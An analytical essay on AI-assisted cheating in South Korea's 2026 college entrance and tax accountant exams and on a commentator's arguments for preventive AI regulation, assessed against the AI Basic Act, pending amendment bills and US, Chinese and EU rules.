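On 15 October, the institute that runs the Suneung published instructions to candidates that named smart glasses as a banned item for the first time. Anyone who wore them during the exam would lose that year's result and the right to sit the next one, and supervisors could treat a refusal to be checked as cheating (박정민 (2026), in *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효*). By the end of the month, the government wanted criminal charges and a three-year exam ban for cheating, according to CNA's *South Korea seeks criminal charges, 3-year exam ban for cheating* (2026).

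### The confession and the exam

The case that caused the most alarm came from the 2026 tax accountant exam. The top scorer's 397.5 points out of 400 in the first stage made people suspicious. On 13 November, the agency in charge still had no concrete evidence of cheating, and its four supervisors had noticed nothing odd (이아영 (2026), in *안경 쓰고 AI로 답 찾는다*). Two days later, the candidate confessed in a YouTube video. According to ABC News' *AI cheating fears spook South Korea ahead of high-stakes college entrance exam* (2026), a hidden micro-camera photographed the questions, a generative AI tool solved them, and the candidate read the answers on a smartphone.

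The minister refused to postpone the Suneung, which was three days away, and admitted that the ministry could not stop every new method of cheating. Officials said they could not use radio detectors or thermal cameras that year, partly because they had not tried them at the mock exams in June and September (김동현 (2026), in *"중급닌자시험 보라고?"*). The ministry had therefore missed two chances to test the equipment after the TOEIC case in May. Officials also had no legal basis for searching candidates or their bags without consent.

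On 17 November, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced extra supervisors, checks of all glasses and watches, and close checks of collars, sleeves and buttons. The government also planned to switch off public Wi-Fi at exam sites. The opposition pointed out that phones would still work over the mobile network (조정훈 (2026), in *정부, '수능 대책' 발표에 與 "관리·감독 철저"*).

Supervisors recorded 111 cases of cheating involving electronic devices at the exam. In one, a candidate copied numbers onto the maths answer sheet without showing any working and kept touching the frame of their glasses. When a supervisor asked for the glasses, the candidate calmly handed over an ordinary pair (박아름 (2026), in *수능 AI 부정행위자, 이렇게 커닝했다*). Police opened investigations into four cases reported from exam sites and looked into 19 online posts confessing to cheating or announcing it (안 (2026), in *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사*).

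Total cheating cases rose 70% from the year before, and those involving smart devices rose 3.6-fold (곽 (2026), in *올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증, 스마트기기 적발 3.6배*). Closer inspection probably explains some of the increase. Nobody knows how many people cheated undetected, and the tax exam shows that a careful cheat could get through two rounds.

The government is still looking for people who used AI to cheat. It is analysing Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals that supervisors recorded on exam day, and working with AI companies to find anyone who uploaded the paper during the exam. It has extended the search to the 2025 exam and asked education offices to keep the old papers as evidence (손지혜 (2026), in *수능 끝나도 AI 부정행위 추적 계속*). The president accepted the minister's resignation on 22 November. At a meeting in parliament the next day, a mock exam writer blamed everything on the late response, and the head of an alternative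 school reported hearing of students who came in short sleeves to avoid suspicion (김 (2026), in *12년 공부하고 잠재적 범죄자*).

Jeon told 박 much the same, saying that the education authorities' July meeting had produced no real measures and that they had rushed out a plan only a week before the exam. No separate account of the meeting has turned up. Reuters' *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates* (2026) reports that smart devices were added to the list of banned items in July, so the authorities did do something that month. The October rules came five weeks before the exam. Jeon was therefore wrong about some of the dates, but right about the delay, because a ban is of little use if supervisors cannot find the devices, and the main effort to find them began three days before the exam.

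### Jeon's argument for prevention

Jeon compared the government's response to the Korean proverb about mending the stable after losing the ox. If Jeon is right about how strongly AI affects people and how fast it develops, a government that waits for harm will keep responding late, and the harm may be large. The Suneung is a good example, since punishing cheats afterwards does not give honest candidates a fair exam.

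Jeon expected the same mistake in three other areas, the first of which was hacking. Jeon said AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now let anyone become a hacker. Jeon mentioned a recent leak of personal data from one of Korea's five big financial companies and an attack in France that warmed internet-connected refrigerators and spoiled the food. Jeon said bank transfers or public infrastructure could be next, with damage possibly reaching hundreds of trillions of won, but gave no source for the French case or basis for the estimate.

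Jeon said that human pilots used to steer drones, but drones in Ukraine, the Middle East and Iran now use AI to kill people at once. Armoured vehicles, aircraft and ships are getting AI too, and a startup is building humanoid killer robots. Jeon thought that unless the whole world regulates such weapons, criminal groups would probably use robots routinely for terrorist attacks in places like Gwanghwamun, in central Seoul.

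Jeon's most sweeping forecast was that everyone will eventually lose work to AI. Jeon acknowledged that AI is mostly replacing software developers and professionals so far, but saw no chance of the forecast being wrong because the technology moves so fast. Speed alone does not prove the forecast, because employers also need AI to be cheaper than people, and customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher even when a machine is available. Even if AI displaced only a tenth of workers within a few years, though, the government would need a plan for their incomes, and Jeon complained that there was none.

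### The proposed penalties

Jeon would turn to law where guidelines fail. For the Suneung, Jeon suggested a ten-year ban for anyone who cheats with AI, and a rule that smart glasses must light up or make a sound when switched on. Jeon also wanted the law to punish building killer robots.

The government was already considering measures similar to both of Jeon's exam proposals. On 16 November, two weeks before the interview, the minister proposed lengthening the ban from one year to between three and ten years, Reuters reported. Jeon's proposed ban was at the strict end of that range. An education official said the same day that the government was debating whether to make manufacturers add flashing lights or sounds.

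The ban works after the fact, which is the drawback Jeon criticised. It can deter people only if they expect to be caught, and the tax exam candidate had good reason not to expect that. A ten-year ban would also make mistakes much more harmful. A supervisor who wrongly reports an 18-year-old could keep that person out of the exam until age 28, so the appeals procedure that teachers asked for would become more important.

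The signal rule is closer to real prevention. 최운호 (2026), a former head of information security at the UN refugee agency, makes a similar case in the column *진화하는 AI 안경...시험부정 이렇게 막아야*. Devices get smaller and more ordinary every year, so 최운호 wants them to identify themselves rather than relying on people to spot them. This would help a supervisor in a room of thirty candidates, and also someone in a changing room who does not want to be filmed. However, the signal would stop casual cheats more often than determined ones, who could cover a light with tape or buy glasses abroad. A rule for smart glasses would also not have covered the hidden camera in the tax exam.

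### What the AI Basic Act requires

Jeon called Korean AI regulation close to nonexistent and dismissed the penalties in the AI Basic Act as a slap on the wrist. The Act both promotes and regulates AI. According to 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's guide for companies, it covers companies that develop AI or build someone else's AI into their own product, such as an online shop whose chatbot uses a bought-in language model. Having staff who use AI only to summarise internal documents does not by itself bring a company under the Act.

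The Act's main duties are of two kinds:

- **High-impact AI.** Before offering a product, a company must check whether it falls into this category, which can include systems for lending and medical care as well as hiring. If it does, the company has to deal with questions such as whether it can explain the system's decisions and whether a person can oversee them. The science ministry will give a ruling in unclear cases.
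- **Notice and labelling.** Companies must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. They must label what generative AI produces, and do so more clearly for sound, images and video that people could mistake for real.

These duties would apply to some of the harms Jeon worries about, so "nonexistent" is too strong. Job applicants assessed by software have legal protection that did not exist when the association signed its agreement with Genesis Lab in 2023. But the Act does little about exam cheating. A candidate who photographs a test paper already knows that the answer comes from AI, so a notice makes no difference.

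Jeon has a better case on penalties. As passed, the Act caps fines at 30 million won, which a large company could treat as a minor business expense. That is less than a third of what the privacy regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay over Lee Luda. The science ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its main duties on high-risk AI, and up to 35 million euros or 7% for prohibited uses. Even the 15 million euro cap is several hundred times the Korean one.

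The EU's rules are taking effect later than Korea's, however. 이 notes that the EU recently postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring and credit scoring systems, to December 2027. Its duties to disclose chatbots and label AI output have applied since 2 August 2026. For now, a company that sells hiring software has duties under Korea's AI law that the EU has postponed, though the Korean fines are small and delayed.

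### Amendments and pending bills

Amendments to the Act took effect on 21 July 2026. They mainly strengthened the parts that promote AI, including its use in the public sector, and created a scheme for confirming AI products for public procurement. This fits Jeon's complaint that officials think first about industry.

Members of parliament have proposed much more. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. Several deal with dangers that Jeon named:

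- Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety.
- Kim Hyun's would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and manage the security risks of connecting it to other systems.
- Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before they use AI.
- Jeon Jong-deok's would add systems that assign work or manage staff to the high-impact category.
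- Another would count children and adolescents among the groups vulnerable to AI and require policies to protect them.

Kim Hyun's bill comes closest to Jeon's idea of prevention, because it would require a company to limit an agent before anyone misused it. It would do less against a criminal who runs an agent privately. Jeon Jong-deok's bill concerns how employers treat the workers they keep, so it would not address mass job loss. As of 7 August, seven of the nine bills were in committee and two were open for public comment.

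### The United States and China

Jeon also said that Korea regulates AI less than the United States and China, the two countries that lead the industry. He cited American state laws on chatbots and children, New York's ban on AI in primary and middle school lessons, a similar rule in Norway, a US bill to ban superintelligence, and China's labelling of deepfakes.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to take measures against sexual material for minors. Jeon said that US states stop children from using chatbots for too long, but California's law only requires the chatbot to remind young users to take a break at least every three hours. Korea's general duties of notice and labelling do not address these harms directly.

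Jeon cited no law or date for the school rules in New York and Norway, so they are harder to assess. They would bind schools rather than AI companies. The closest Korean equivalent in Jeon's own work is the Jeonbuk guideline, which is voluntary.

The Chinese example gives Jeon's argument little support. China has required labels on AI-generated content under detailed national rules since September 2025, but Korea's Act requires labels too. The superintelligence bill is also weak evidence, because a bill has no legal force until it passes. Counting proposed bills would make Korea look very strict, since members of its current parliament proposed 477 that mention AI in about 29 months.

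So the comparison depends on the harm. Some American states protect children from chatbots more directly than Korea does. But Korea has a national law on high-impact AI, while Jeon's American examples come from individual states. It would have been easier for Jeon to defend the claim that Korea lacks rules for specific harms, which the exam scandal also suggests.

### Competitiveness

Those 477 bills can also be used to argue against Jeon. On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body of officials and private members, approved a framework for AI legislation. The committee found that members of parliament were proposing AI bills at about 4.7 times the monthly rate of the previous parliament. 박종진 (2026) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* that the committee wants lawmakers to consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, and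 to make the rules more predictable for companies.

The concern is reasonable. A small company building a medical chatbot might have to satisfy a health law, a privacy law, the AI Basic Act and whatever parliament passes next. A large foreign competitor can hire lawyers for each, while the small company may have to delay or drop its product. Some duties also bring little safety for their cost. To reduce the burden on business, Kim Woo-young's bill would remove the labelling duty where AI has only corrected colours or generated a background. If the EU, with the toughest law, has postponed its high-risk rules, Korean companies can fairly ask why they should go first. A Korean rule on signals in smart glasses would add another cost, because manufacturers might have to make a special version for Korea.

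Jeon replied to 박 that this worry comes from mistaking all ethics and safety for regulation that holds AI back. Jeon said that a company that refuses to obey a ban on secretly filming people in a bathhouse is a bad company, and that nobody could seriously want killer robots or sexual deepfakes to go unpunished. Jeon added that leading AI companies had themselves taken steps to keep their systems from producing hate speech or explaining how to commit suicide or make weapons. According to 박's summary, Jeon thought developing technology and ethics together would give Korea a strength of its own.

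Jeon's reply answers an objection that few companies would make. The dispute is about companies' duties for lawful products: what to label, how to explain a rejected loan, and how much to test before release. Jeon's examples are all crimes or close to it, so they do not show how much those duties should cost companies. The point about leading companies also supports voluntary measures at least as well as stricter law. Still, the reply shows that Jeon's programme is more moderate than the criticism of "nonexistent" regulation suggests. Apart from the signal in smart glasses, most of what Jeon wants from the law would fall on people who cheat or commit crimes, and would cost an honest AI company little.

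### A National AI Ethics Committee

Jeon's main institutional proposal was a National AI Ethics Committee under the prime minister's office to coordinate AI ethics across government. The Strategy Committee already coordinates AI policy. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the November framework would centre on the AI Basic Act so that companies could plan ahead and the public could feel safe (조벼리 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*).

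Safety and trust is one of the framework's four areas, and preventing misuse is another. The framework also calls for new legislation where the law has gaps on defence and security, which is relevant to Jeon's fear of autonomous weapons. But one of its four basic directions is to respond immediately when adverse effects occur. Jeon objects to this order, in which the response follows the harm. The committee approved the framework 13 days before the Suneung, when cheating with AI glasses had been in the news for months.

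A separate ethics committee could press for earlier action because it would not also have to promote the industry, but it probably could not have prevented the exam scandal. The education ministry knew about smart glasses by the summer but lacked tested detectors and the legal power to search, and a committee that only gave advice would have supplied neither. The committee would have needed the authority to make the ministry try out detectors at the September mock exam, or to bring a bill on searches to parliament in time. A body under the prime minister might also struggle to overrule a presidential committee when safety and growth conflict. 박's summary describes the proposed committee's place in government and its purpose, but not its powers.
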